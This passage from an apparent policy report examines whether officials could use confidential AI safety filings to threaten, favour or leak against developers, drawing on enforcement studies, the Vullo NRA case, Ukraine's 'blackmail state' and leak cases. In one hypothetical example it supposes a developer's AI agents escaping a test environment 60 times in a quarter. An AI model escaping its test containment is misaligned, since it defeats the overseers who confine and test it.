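If inspectors detect 60% of the violations at a plant that commits 10, and 30% at a plant that commits 20, they detect six at each. If they record every violation they detect, the two plants have the same record, although the second broke the rules twice as often.

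From 2000 to 2012, US nuclear power plants in the West had over two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as those in the Southeast, according to a congressional study described in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants*. The study treated the gap as a sign of inconsistent enforcement, but the Western plants may simply have committed more violations. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) addressed this kind of ambiguity by estimating how much detection rates varied among federal inspectors and accounting for violations they had missed. Such estimates depend on the model's assumptions because nobody can count undetected violations directly.

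About half of SEC investigations involve firms that lobby, and about a quarter involve firms with an active political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's staff give money to candidates. Both shares are more than double those among firms in general, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lobbying Against Enforcement*. These figures don't establish that the SEC targets politically active companies. A firm may start lobbying because it is in trouble, and large firms may both lobby more and attract more investigations.

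Safety filings would distort enforcement numbers further, because the most candid developer supplies the most evidence against itself. If California's Attorney General sued that developer more often than others, he or she might be punishing candour, or might be suing where there was evidence.

### Four studies of political influence

The best studies compare companies that behave alike but differ in political importance. Heitz and colleagues did this by studying US firms whose PACs gave money to candidates for Congress between 1980 and 2010, in races decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so firms that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble firms that backed narrow losers. The sample had 4,805 firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year.

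Firms with a larger share of winners among the politicians they backed were no less likely to face an EPA investigation under the Clean Air Act, but they received fewer and smaller penalties. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, or about 32 percentage points, was associated with total penalties about 4.4% lower. Air monitors near the firms' plants showed no clear difference in pollution, apart from weak evidence that connected firms emitted more carbon monoxide. Penalties were lower still for firms that had backed senior politicians or members of committees that oversee the EPA or its budget. A firm's penalties rose when a politician it had backed later lost office.

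This is the strongest of the four designs, and it suggests that the favours came late in the process, after the EPA had opened a file. The effect is modest, and the 4.4% figure is sensitive to the unit in which penalties are measured. This is because most firms paid nothing in most years, and the researchers handled the zeros by adding one to each penalty before taking logarithms. The study also can't show what any politician or official said.

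*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found a similar pattern in financial regulation. Its initial sample was more than 7,300 cases between 1996 and 2006 in which companies had corrected their published accounts, which often prompts an SEC inquiry. Firms with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement and paid less when they did. International Business Times reports that giving $1 million more through a PAC over five years was associated with half the chance of prosecution. That is a large sum for a PAC, equal to 100 donations at the $10,000 limit that Heitz and colleagues cite for one candidate in one election cycle.

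Starting from corrected accounts makes the firms more comparable, but some corrections fix honest mistakes and others reveal fraud. Firms also choose how much to donate, so well-run companies might both donate more and commit less fraud. In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found that the SEC reviewed connected firms' financial reports more often, raised more issues and assigned more senior staff. They argue that an agency under those firms' control would not behave this way. This finding and the earlier one could both be true if the SEC watches prominent firms closely but hesitates to sue them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015) offers another explanation: politicians may press the SEC on behalf of voters, whether or not the firm has donated.

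*The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation* (Gulen and Myers, 2018) examines whether regulators go easy on facilities in battleground states, where voters can decide a presidential election. The study compared facilities across the border between a battleground state and another state, matching each with one in the same industry within 25 miles. The sample covered 11,398 facilities between 1976 and 2014. Regulators found Clean Water Act violations at a rate of 10.9% a year in battleground states and 22.8% across the border.

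About half of that gap disappeared when the researchers followed the same facilities as their states gained or lost battleground status. The remaining 5.9 percentage points came almost entirely from states that run the permit programme themselves under the EPA's supervision. There was no significant difference where the EPA ran the programme directly, but it did so in only a few states.

The published version, *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024), finds that part of the gap exists because facilities in battleground states have looser permit limits, so the same discharge can be legal on one side of a state border and illegal on the other. Politics may still explain the looser limits, but that would be favouritism in writing the rules rather than in enforcing them.

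Officials could also be lenient toward companies they expect to fight back. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, proposed that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to contest decisions. Their mathematical model predicts that big donors will comply less than small donors but face less monitoring. They found strong evidence for this in data on inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found weaker support for a second prediction, that firms cut their political spending once they have a problem the public can see. The sample is small, and the companies chose their own spending, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

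All four studies find that companies or places with political weight get gentler treatment, but none tests whether officials punish critics. The closest result is that penalties rise after a firm's ally loses office, but a firm can lose protection without being targeted for retaliation. Sparing allies still puts everyone else at a relative disadvantage, which would matter to two developers competing for the same customers. The claim that officials look for violations by people who have offended them needs other evidence, most of which comes from individual cases.

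### Universities and their foreign-gift reports

Since 1986, Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has required American universities to report gifts and contracts from any foreign source that provides $250,000 or more in a calendar year. The reports are due to the Education Department twice a year.

On 14 April 2025, Harvard publicly rejected the Trump administration's demands about the university's hiring, admissions and governance. The government froze more than $2 billion in grants that day. Within the week, the Education Department announced that it had found Harvard's foreign-gift reports incomplete and inaccurate. It demanded records about the gifts, expelled foreign students, and visiting researchers with ties to foreign governments. The department opened similar investigations of UC Berkeley later that month, the University of Pennsylvania in May and the University of Michigan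 in July.

Education Secretary Linda McMahon said that Harvard had not been fully transparent and that the request was a first step towards making sure foreign entities were not manipulating the university. Harvard replied that it had filed its reports for decades. The department also gave specific reasons in other cases, saying that Pennsylvania had disclosed no foreign funding until 2019 and that Michigan had reported tens of millions of dollars late.

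The officials' explanation has some historical support. The first Trump administration investigated Harvard and Yale under the same law in February 2020, five years before the dispute over Harvard's governance, and its inquiries led universities to report billions of dollars they had previously left out. Enforcing a neglected law is a legitimate priority. But the timing suggests retaliation, because the request arrived days after Harvard's refusal, while several other federal agencies were also taking action against the university. Both explanations could be true, since Harvard's reports may have contained real errors that officials would have ignored without the dispute. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how many universities had filed equally faulty reports without hearing from officials.

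The case is relevant to AI developers because the law required Harvard to submit the reports, and officials then used alleged flaws in them to justify much broader demands. The reporting law's own penalties are mild. The government can sue to make a university comply and can recover its costs if the failure was knowing or wilful, but Harvard had far more to lose in research grants.

Unlike safety filings, foreign-gift reports are public records by law, so journalists can compare Harvard's with those of other universities. The duty to report a gift also depends mainly on a dollar amount, which is harder to dispute than whether something "materially increased catastrophic risk". A hostile official would therefore find it easier to allege a violation in a safety filing, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the official had been fair.

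### Mortgage records and the president's opponents

Bill Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he also chairs both companies. The companies buy home loans from lenders, so they hold documents on millions of borrowers. In 2025 Pulte sent the Justice Department a series of referrals, or requests to consider prosecution, that accused prominent people of lying on mortgage documents. He usually alleged that, to get a cheaper loan, the borrower had misdescribed how they would use a property.

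His targets included New York Attorney General Letitia James, who had won a civil fraud judgment against Donald Trump; Senator Adam Schiff, who had led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial; Representative Eric Swalwell, another Democratic critic; and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, which Trump was pressing to cut interest rates. All four denied wrongdoing.

Pulte said that he would pursue mortgage fraud by Republicans and Democrats alike. ProPublica tested that claim in September 2025 by looking for people with similar records, and found three members of Trump's cabinet who had called more than one home their primary residence on mortgages. They also denied wrongdoing, and such mortgages can be legal, but the comparison weakens the claim that Pulte was applying a neutral rule.

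The referrals have not led to a conviction of James. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of Pulte, reports that prosecutors indicted her in October 2025. A federal judge dismissed the case because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan. Two grand juries then refused to indict James again. Kurtz mentions no charges against Schiff but reports that the Justice Department began to examine whether Pulte and others had improperly shared information about its Schiff investigation.

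Trump tried to fire Cook without waiting for a prosecution, saying he could no longer trust her integrity, but the Supreme Court blocked the attempt (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October 2026 he set up a White House committee to investigate the same allegations and ordered a hearing for 5 November that Cook "shall" attend (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee biased. Kevin Hassett, one of its members, said the hearing had moved to December (The Dispute Index, *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyer has since said she has "no legal obligation" to appear (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). More than a year after the accusation, Cook still has to defend her job, although no court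 has found that she did anything wrong.

How Pulte obtained the records is also in dispute. Fannie Mae investigators looked into complaints that senior officials had improperly told staff to open mortgage documents belonging to James and others, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Kurtz summarises. The housing agency's acting inspector general, its internal watchdog, passed their findings to federal prosecutors, partly because the findings might help James's defence. The administration then asked him to step down and fired about a dozen of Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations staff. In autumn 2026 Pulte moved to cut the inspector general's budget by more than 60%. Pulte denies improperly pulling any internal files.

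Pulte may also have used the records against a colleague. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Journal's report that Pulte examined the mortgages of Blanche, then the second-ranking official at the Justice Department. Some officials believed he wanted material to pressure Blanche and others to speed up the investigations. If they were right, Pulte, who controlled only the first steps of enforcement, was trying to influence the later ones.

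The mortgage referrals provide better evidence than the four studies do that officials sometimes search existing files for material on opponents, but they are a limited guide to what would happen to AI developers. The borrowers wrote their statements to obtain private loans, years before anyone in government took an interest in them, whereas a developer's lawyers know that a regulator will read the safety filing. Mortgage fraud can also lead to prison, while SB 53 provides only for civil fines. There are millions of mortgages, so reporters could find cabinet members with similar paperwork. If California sued one developer over a confidential summary, there might be only four or five comparable summaries, and reporters could not obtain them.

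Who controls the later steps also matters. Pulte and the prosecutors worked in different agencies but under the same president, and it took a judge and two grand juries to stop the case against James. A California governor who wanted to use SB 53 to punish a developer for its criticism would have to persuade the Attorney General, who is elected separately and might be a political rival.

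## How threats and favours work without formal action

An official who finds a violation in a safety filing can profit from it without suing the developer or leaking anything. It may be enough that the developer knows the official could do either.

A self-interested official often gains more from holding a violation in reserve than from suing over it. A lawsuit takes up lawyers' time, a judge may reject it, and any fine goes to the state. A win brings good headlines once, and after the developer has paid its penalty, it has no reason to do the official any favours. Holding the violation in reserve takes almost no effort, and the official can bring it up whenever they want something from the developer, such as an endorsement or silence about a bill. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary leniency.

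The economist Fred McChesney built a theory of regulation around bargains of this kind. Earlier economists had concentrated on rent creation, where a "rent" is income above what a firm would earn under full competition. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* explains their view that interest groups seek rules that raise their incomes and repay politicians with votes, contributions or public praise. McChesney's *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) added rent extraction, in which a politician threatens to take away income that a firm already earns, and the firm pays the politician to leave it alone. An Independent Institute review of his later book, *Money for Nothing*, says he mainly criticised the older models for treating politicians as passive brokers. He meant his own model to supplement them.

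In McChesney's typical case of rent extraction, a politician threatens a firm that has done nothing wrong with a new law. An official with a damaging safety filing has an easier task, because one official can use an existing file against one developer. A bill needs a majority, and because it would affect a whole industry, each firm can wait for the others to pay. But rent extraction is hard to prove in either setting, because nothing visible happens when a threat works. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a bill died because firms paid or because it never had the votes.

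### How much a threat is worth

For a threat based on a violation, an official's leverage over a developer comes to:

leverage = (chance of action if the developer refuses − chance of action if it complies) × (expected fine + expected loss from publicity)

"Action" can mean a lawsuit or a leak. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the fine and the publicity arrive together. It also leaves out the cost of the favour. A developer that cares only about money will grant the favour if it costs less than the leverage.

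If the official would treat the developer the same way whatever it did, the first bracket is zero, and so is the leverage, however damaging the file. An attorney general who sues over every late report can badly harm a developer but can't win its praise by threatening to sue, because praise would not prevent the lawsuit. An attorney general who never sues has no leverage either.

The two probabilities in the formula are the developer's own estimates, so an honest official can have leverage without wanting it. A company that believes the office sues its critics will keep quiet, even if nobody in the office has ever considered suing one. After a federal directive led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, some other developers may have raised their estimates of how much a dispute with the government could harm them.

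A gap between the two chances can also be legitimate. An office that goes easier on companies that admit they were late is using its leverage to get more honest reports, which is a purpose of the law.

The invented developer worth $500 billion faced an expected fine of $2.8 million in California for its four possible violations. In this example, publicity would reduce its value by 1%, or $5 billion. The developer thinks the chance of action is 15% if it refuses the official's request and 5% if it complies.

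- expected loss if it refuses: 0.15 × $5.0028 billion = about $750 million
- expected loss if it complies: 0.05 × $5.0028 billion = about $250 million
- leverage: about $500 million

The fine accounts for only $280,000 of that $500 million. The table shows how the result changes with the fine and the publicity, with the gap held at 10 percentage points.

| Threatened loss | Size of the loss | Leverage |
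|---|---|---|
| California's expected fine and a 1% fall in value | $5.0028 billion | About $500 million |
| California's expected fine alone | $2.8 million | $280,000 |
| The EU's maximum fine alone | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| The EU's maximum fine and a 1% fall in value | $6.5 billion | $650 million |

Without publicity, the California official's leverage equals about three minutes of the developer's revenue, which would hardly persuade it to withdraw a critical blog post. The EU's fine of up to $1.5 billion gives an official substantial leverage even if the case stays confidential. If the Commission had a 70% chance of proving its case and then imposed the full fine, the leverage from the fine alone would be $105 million.

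The 1% fall in value is an assumption, and the California result depends almost entirely on it. A fall of 0.1% would reduce the leverage to about $50 million. Shareholders would bear this loss, so managers might weigh it differently from a fine, depending on how much of their pay is in shares.

Lower fines would therefore do little to protect this developer from a hostile official in California. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53, the expected fine would have been $28 million, and the official's leverage would have been only about $2.5 million greater. Halving the 10-point gap would reduce the official's leverage by about $250 million.

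### When a developer would believe the threat

A threat affects the developer's estimates only if the developer thinks the official might carry it out, and doing so can harm the official or their office. A lawsuit takes lawyers away from other cases, may let the developer demand the office's internal messages, and could end in a public defeat. A leak takes fewer resources but could end the official's career if someone traces it. A developer with good lawyers may decide that an official who threatens a $2.8 million case is bluffing.

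An official who leaks damaging facts can also no longer threaten to release them. If the developer refuses a demand, the official may therefore gain little from a leak except revenge. An official with several damaging facts can avoid this problem by releasing one and withholding the rest.

A developer can also remove the threat by publishing the facts first, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, whatever its reasons. But the developer then suffers the publicity for certain. In the invented example, refusing carries an expected loss of about $750 million. Publishing would be cheaper only if the company's own announcement did less than about 15% of the damage the official could do.

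Repeated dealings make some threats more believable. Suppose an official expects to deal with five developers for four years. Suing one of them might not be worth the money on its own, but it would make the other four take the next threat more seriously. Developers also have to think ahead, because one that yields in March shows that it can be pressured, and the official still has its file in June and could threaten it again. California's one-year limit on suing for penalties gradually removes old violations from those the official can threaten to sue over, but new risk summaries may add others.

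A promised favour is worth nothing unless the official can also deliver it. Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services could promise not to send a report to the Attorney General, but they could not stop the Attorney General from learning the same facts from a whistleblower and suing. The European Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines, so its promise of leniency would be worth more. A promise from an official who is about to leave office is worth less, because it can't bind a successor.

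An official's promise is worth less when several agencies hold the same file. Suppose two other agencies have it, and each has a 30% chance of acting on it whatever the developer does for the first official. If their decisions are independent, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither acts. Assuming a second release of the same facts does no further harm, the first official's decision matters only in that case. The 10-point gap therefore shrinks to 4.9 points, and the leverage falls from about $500 million to about $245 million.

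This gives some support to Narayan's proposal that states exchange confidential AI safety reports. Exchanging them would make each official's promise to stay silent less valuable, although more officials could ask for favours. The benefit would disappear if all the agencies answered to one person, as Bill Pulte's housing agency and the Justice Department did.

### Ukraine's "blackmail state"

The political scientist Keith Darden called Ukraine under Leonid Kuchma, its president from 1994 to 2005, a "blackmail state" that routinely used threats like these to maintain control. In his account, its leaders tolerated corruption among officials and businesses, collected evidence of it, and enforced the law against people who became disloyal. Darden drew on secret recordings of Kuchma's conversations, though Kuchma disputed their authenticity. According to Human Rights Watch, the opposition politician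 Oleksandr Moroz revealed the recordings' existence in November 2000.

In return for its tolerance, the state could press businessmen for money, political support or testimony against its opponents, according to openDemocracy. Riabchuk (2018), in *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»*, traces the system to the first years of independence, when institutions built for Soviet rule could not function without the Communist Party directing them. In his view, blackmail made the state look effective at tax collection and repression, but only postponed the reforms it needed.

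The gap in the formula was very wide. A loyal official with a thick file might face almost no chance of prosecution, while a disloyal one might face near certainty. Tolerating crime also added material to the files. An honest regional governor would have been harder to control than a corrupt one, so the state had a reason not to discourage corruption.

Like Kuchma's files, safety filings record possible violations before anyone has decided to enforce the law. Developers write the filings themselves, so the state doesn't need surveillance to get the information. But most of the conduct they describe is lawful, and violating SB 53 can bring a fine, whereas a Ukrainian businessman could fear prison.

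American courts are also more independent. An American official can't count on a judge to convict whomever the government dislikes, and the target can sue the official for retaliation. In Ukraine, even the head of the Supreme Court, Vasyl Onopenko, may have been a target. He gave up the post in 2011, under a later president, Viktor Yanukovych, and a Yanukovych loyalist replaced him. Ukrainian experts claimed that Onopenko had agreed not to seek another term in exchange for an end to criminal charges against his daughter, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine*. If they were right, the authorities used the charges to remove a judge who could have limited this kind of pressure.

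Independent courts give developers much less protection against bad publicity. In the invented example, a judge who always sided with the state would raise the expected fine from $2.8 million to $4 million. That would add only $120,000 to the official's leverage, which is already about $500 million. Nearly all of that leverage comes from bad publicity, which the developer could suffer long before a judge heard the case.

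### The NRA, Lloyd's and New York's financial regulator

American judges have examined one alleged bargain of this kind in detail, though the case never went to trial. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo of using insurance violations to turn insurers against it. Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, under Governor Andrew Cuomo. She could open investigations, bring civil charges, settle them and refer possible crimes to the state's Attorney General.

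The NRA endorsed insurance for its members and took a share of the premiums. Lockton administered the policies, and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote them. One programme, Carry Guard, broke New York law by covering gun owners even for intentional criminal acts. The NRA also promoted it without the required state licence. In September 2017 a gun-control group reported Carry Guard to a New York prosecutor, who passed the tip to Vullo's department. By mid-November Lockton and Chubb had suspended the programme, and Vullo then widened her investigation to the other insurance that the NRA endorsed.

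On 14 February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and some companies cut ties with the NRA. Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's on 27 February. The central allegation in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerns what she told them.

According to the NRA, Vullo said she and Cuomo wanted to use their powers to weaken the group. She also raised technical infractions, unrelated to the NRA, in the wider market for this type of insurance. She allegedly said her department would be "less interested in pursuing" those infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The NRA says Lloyd's agreed. In exchange, the department would act only against the Lloyd's syndicates, or underwriting groups, that served the NRA, and would ignore others that wrote similar policies. The complaint lists the New York State Bar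 Association among the organisations that offered such policies.

On 19 April Vullo sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA and to manage the "reputational risks". In a joint press release with Cuomo, she urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties with the NRA. Lloyd's announced on 9 May that it was ending its NRA business. All three insurance companies settled with the department that year. They admitted violations, paid a total of $13.3 million, and gave up NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, including lawful ones.

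The lawsuit left the main allegations untested:

| Point | Status when the case ended |
|---|---|
| Some NRA-endorsed insurance was illegal | The insurers admitted it and the NRA conceded it |
| Vullo publicly urged companies to reconsider their ties with the NRA | Her letters and the press release show it |
| Lockton left because it feared losing its New York licence | The NRA alleged it, citing a call from Lockton's chairman |
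| Vullo offered to overlook unrelated infractions | The NRA alleged it, and no court decided whether it was true |
| Vullo acted in order to punish or suppress the NRA's speech | The NRA alleged it, and no court decided whether it was true |

Minutes of a later Lloyd's board meeting give the NRA's account some support. The directors thought the investigation had turned the gun issue into a "regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter". This suggests Lloyd's felt pressure from the regulator, but it doesn't establish what Vullo offered. In a summary on Georgetown Law's *National Rifle Association (NRA) v. Vullo* page, her lawyers stress that she was investigating conduct that everyone now agrees was unlawful.

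If Vullo made the offer, it was well suited to its purpose, because she controlled the investigation and the settlement and so could deliver the leniency. Complying was also easy for Lloyd's, which cared less about the NRA's message than the NRA did. The Supreme Court noted that this makes a speaker's business partners attractive targets for an official who wants to silence the speaker.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

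The NRA sued in May 2018 under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that Vullo had only expressed her views and enforced the law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in May 2024. Because Vullo had asked for dismissal before any evidence was heard, the justices had to assume the NRA's factual claims were true. They said later evidence might prove those claims false.

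The Court held that officials may criticise a group and urge companies to abandon it, as forcefully as they like, but may not use state power to punish or suppress the group's speech. To bring a claim, a plaintiff must describe conduct that someone who knew the context could reasonably understand as a threat of government action for that purpose. Judges can consider the official's authority, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient reacted, but no single factor is decisive.

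An official cannot avoid this rule by offering a favour instead of making a threat. The Court adopted the federal government's argument that the Constitution treats "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way" alike. The same leverage formula applies to both, because it measures only the gap between the two outcomes.

The insurance was illegal, but that did not excuse the alleged threat either. Vullo could pursue the violations, though not to punish the NRA for its views. By the same reasoning, a developer that filed late could still have a claim against an official who used the lateness to silence it.

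Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but warned that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since enforcing any law involves some coercion. She thought the NRA's case might work better as a retaliation claim. An official can defeat such a claim by showing that she would have done the same thing whatever the plaintiff had said, so a developer with a real violation on file could easily lose.

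The First Amendment also doesn't restrict demands for favours unrelated to speech. If an official pressed a developer to open a data centre in a particular district, any limits would come from other laws, such as those on bribery and extortion. The First Amendment does cover a demand for public praise, because it bars officials from using threats to compel or suppress speech.

### Why Vullo did not have to pay

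The Supreme Court left open whether Vullo could be personally liable. Officials have qualified immunity from claims for damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In July 2025 the Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025) held that Vullo had this immunity. Earlier cases had involved pressure on speakers or on those who carried their message, such as a book distributor and a billboard company. No case had clearly applied the rule to a regulator who pressured a speaker's business partners over something other than speech, such as insurance.

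The judges added that Vullo could hardly be expected to have recognised a violation in 2018 when their own court had found none in 2022. They ordered the lower court to dismiss the remaining claims. On 23 February 2026, almost exactly eight years after the meeting with Lloyd's, the Supreme Court refused to review that decision (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The justices gave no explanation, and the refusal effectively ended the suit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*.

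An official who made the same offer today would have a weaker immunity defence, because the 2024 ruling now covers pressure on business partners. Bloomberg Government's commentary *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* reports that courts have since cited the ruling in cases about speakers across the political spectrum. But immunity depends on how closely the facts match earlier cases, and an official could argue that a confidential AI safety filing raises new questions. A developer punished directly for its own speech would have a stronger case, because the Second Circuit's older retaliation cases concern that kind of punishment.

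Vullo's former department will receive New York's AI incident reports when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. There is no sign that its present leaders plan to do anything like what the NRA alleged Vullo did. They would also have less to offer a developer than Vullo had to offer Lloyd's, because only the Attorney General can sue over a missing incident report.

But the department still supervises banks and insurers, some of which may lend to or insure AI developers. An official there who wanted to hurt a developer could pressure those companies, as Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's. The AI office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An advocacy group could therefore prompt officials to open a file on a developer that had reported nothing, much as a gun-control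 group's tip led to the Carry Guard investigation.

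## How leaks and official publicity work

Nearly all of the official's leverage over the hypothetical $500 billion developer came from the threat of bad publicity. Confidential government files do leak, but in most well-known cases no official was trying to punish the people named in them.

### Five ways out of the file

| Route | Who decides | Law that applies | Ease of tracing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
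| Strategic leak | An official who wants an advantage over the developer | Secrecy laws, some with criminal penalties | Hard, unless very few people had the file |
| Whistleblower's leak | An employee or contractor who thinks the public should know | The same secrecy laws, with some protection for whistleblowers | Hard at first, though computer logs may identify the person |
| Accident or theft | Nobody, or the thief | Data-security rules, and computer-crime law for the thief | Usually easy for an accident, often hard for a theft |
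| Lawful transfer, then release | The body that received the file | The recipient's own rules | Easy, because the recipient publishes openly |
| Official publicity | The head of the agency | Few binding standards | Immediate |

Donald Trump's tax returns became public by two of these routes. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), copied them and gave them to the New York Times, which published its findings in September 2020. He also gave ProPublica the tax data of thousands of very rich Americans, and said he believed the public had a right to know. Prosecutors charged him more than two years after ProPublica's first article, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. Littlejohn belongs in the whistleblower's row, although he was exposing how little tax some people paid rather than reporting a crime. He was certainly not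 acting on official strategy, since Trump was president when he took the returns.

The House Ways and Means Committee lawfully obtained six years of Trump's tax returns under a statute that lets it request them from the Treasury. It voted to publish them and released them on 30 December 2022, and nobody went to prison for it. SB 53 allows California officials to send incident reports to the Legislature, so a developer faces a similar risk of publication.

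Accidents can expose far more files than a leaker would choose to. California used to require charities to give the names of their major donors, in confidence, to the state attorney general, whose office now enforces SB 53. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court recounted that the office had put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms on its website. An expert witness also found that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. One of the exposed forms came from a Planned Parenthood group. A Democratic attorney general would be unlikely to target such a group, so its exposure supports the state's account that the postings were a mistake.

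The National Organization for Marriage, which campaigned against same-sex marriage, suspected a political motive when its donor list appeared online in March 2012. An IRS clerk had mistakenly sent out the group's 2008 tax form the year before without removing the donors' names. The man who requested it passed it to the Human Rights Campaign, an opposing group, which published it. In 2014 a federal judge found no evidence that the clerk had acted deliberately.

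Thieves also target regulators' files. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had gained access to emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. A store of AI risk summaries would be an obvious target for foreign spies, who would probably keep what they stole to themselves.

A strategic leak is the hardest of the five to prove, because an official can read a few sentences to a reporter over the phone, and California law protects reporters who refuse to name a source. A company that reports to both California and New York could easily narrow down the suspects by wording its two summaries slightly differently. Any sentence quoted in the press would then point to one office, though an official who expected this would paraphrase.

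An early AI case shows how hard it is for an outsider to identify the source of a leak. On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent OpenAI a demand for documents and answers in a supposedly nonpublic investigation, and it published a copy of the 20-page demand (ArentFox Schiff, *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*). Sam Altman complained on Twitter that the request had begun "with a leak" (The National, 2023). The FTC had no comment (Fortune, 2023). Both the agency and the company had the document, so either could have been the source. The document contained the FTC's questions but none of OpenAI's answers, so the leak is weak evidence about what would happen to a company's filings.

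### What a true fact can leave out

A leaker doesn't have to lie. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer whose chief executive criticises the Attorney General, reports that its agents escaped from a test environment 60 times in a quarter, while its rival Birch reports 12. An official tells a reporter about Alder's 60 escapes.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Escapes | 60 | 12 |
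| Escapes per 10,000 runs | 1.2 | 6 |

For the same amount of testing, Birch's agents escaped five times as often as Alder's. Alder has the higher total because it tested 25 times as much, so the leak hurts Alder for testing more. Readers can't know this because they have only one number from one company.

Alder can't easily correct this. It has never seen Birch's filing, so it can't compare the two. It could publish its own number of test runs, but reporters would then ask what the tests involved, how the agents got out and whether anyone has fixed the weakness. Some of those answers would help an attacker. A hurried denial could violate SB 53, which also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the official can release a second fact that makes the denial look evasive.

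A hospital or bank deciding whether to buy Alder's software might not wait for the explanation. Buyers can often switch to a rival easily, and a purchasing manager who stays with Alder will be blamed if something goes wrong.

Lawmakers may also react to a leak, though not always as the leaker hoped. Two months after the FTC's demand to OpenAI appeared in the press, a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) cited it as evidence that the agency meant to police AI aggressively without explicit authority from Congress. If someone at the FTC leaked the demand to pressure OpenAI, they also gave the agency's critics material to use against it.

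### Standard Chartered in August 2012

An agency that acts openly can do as much damage as a leaker. On 6 August 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services published an order accusing Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about $250 billion in transactions with Iranian clients from American regulators. The department, then run by Benjamin Lawsky, later investigated the National Rifle Association's insurers and will soon receive AI incident reports.

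The order drew on 30,000 pages of the bank's documents and emails, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The order called the bank a "rogue institution" and quoted an executive's alleged outburst to an American colleague, "Who are you to tell us, the rest of the world", which International Adviser reprinted. The remark was widely reported.

Standard Chartered (2012) replied the same day, rejecting the department's portrayal of the facts. It said it was already reviewing its past compliance and discussing the review with several US agencies, including Lawsky's. Investment Executive reported that the bank counted about $14 million in improper transactions, or 0.006% of the $250 billion. The bank argued that nearly all the rest had been legal under an exemption for certain Iranian payments. Both figures could be accurate, since the $250 billion covered everything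 the bank had allegedly concealed, while the bank counted only the transactions it thought had broken sanctions.

Standard Chartered's shares fell about 16% in London the next day, and at the lowest point the bank had lost roughly $17 billion in market value. It was due to appear before the department on 15 August to defend its New York licence, without which it would have struggled to handle dollar payments, but it settled on 14 August. Lawsky's (2012) *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* lists the terms, which included a $340 million penalty and an outside monitor for at least two years. The bank also agreed that the conduct had involved at least $250 billion in transactions, a figure it had disputed a week earlier. Its shares then rose about 5.5% in Hong Kong, according to International Business Times UK's *Standard Chartered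 To Pay $340m Fine over Iran Deals*.

The loss of market value was about 50 times the penalty and, at least for a day, 16 times the 1% fall assumed for the hypothetical AI developer. Publicity didn't cause all of the loss, because investors also feared that the bank would lose its licence, and some of the loss was temporary. But while the price was still low, the bank's managers had to decide whether to fight.

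This was official publicity, under Lawsky's own name and in a formal legal document. There is no sign that he was punishing the bank for anything it had said. The case also had substance, since Standard Chartered paid other American authorities a further $327 million that December over sanctions violations. It is still an uncomfortable example for AI developers, because the bank was already talking to its regulators about past conduct when it unexpectedly found its internal messages in the newspapers.

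### Publicity as a penalty without a trial

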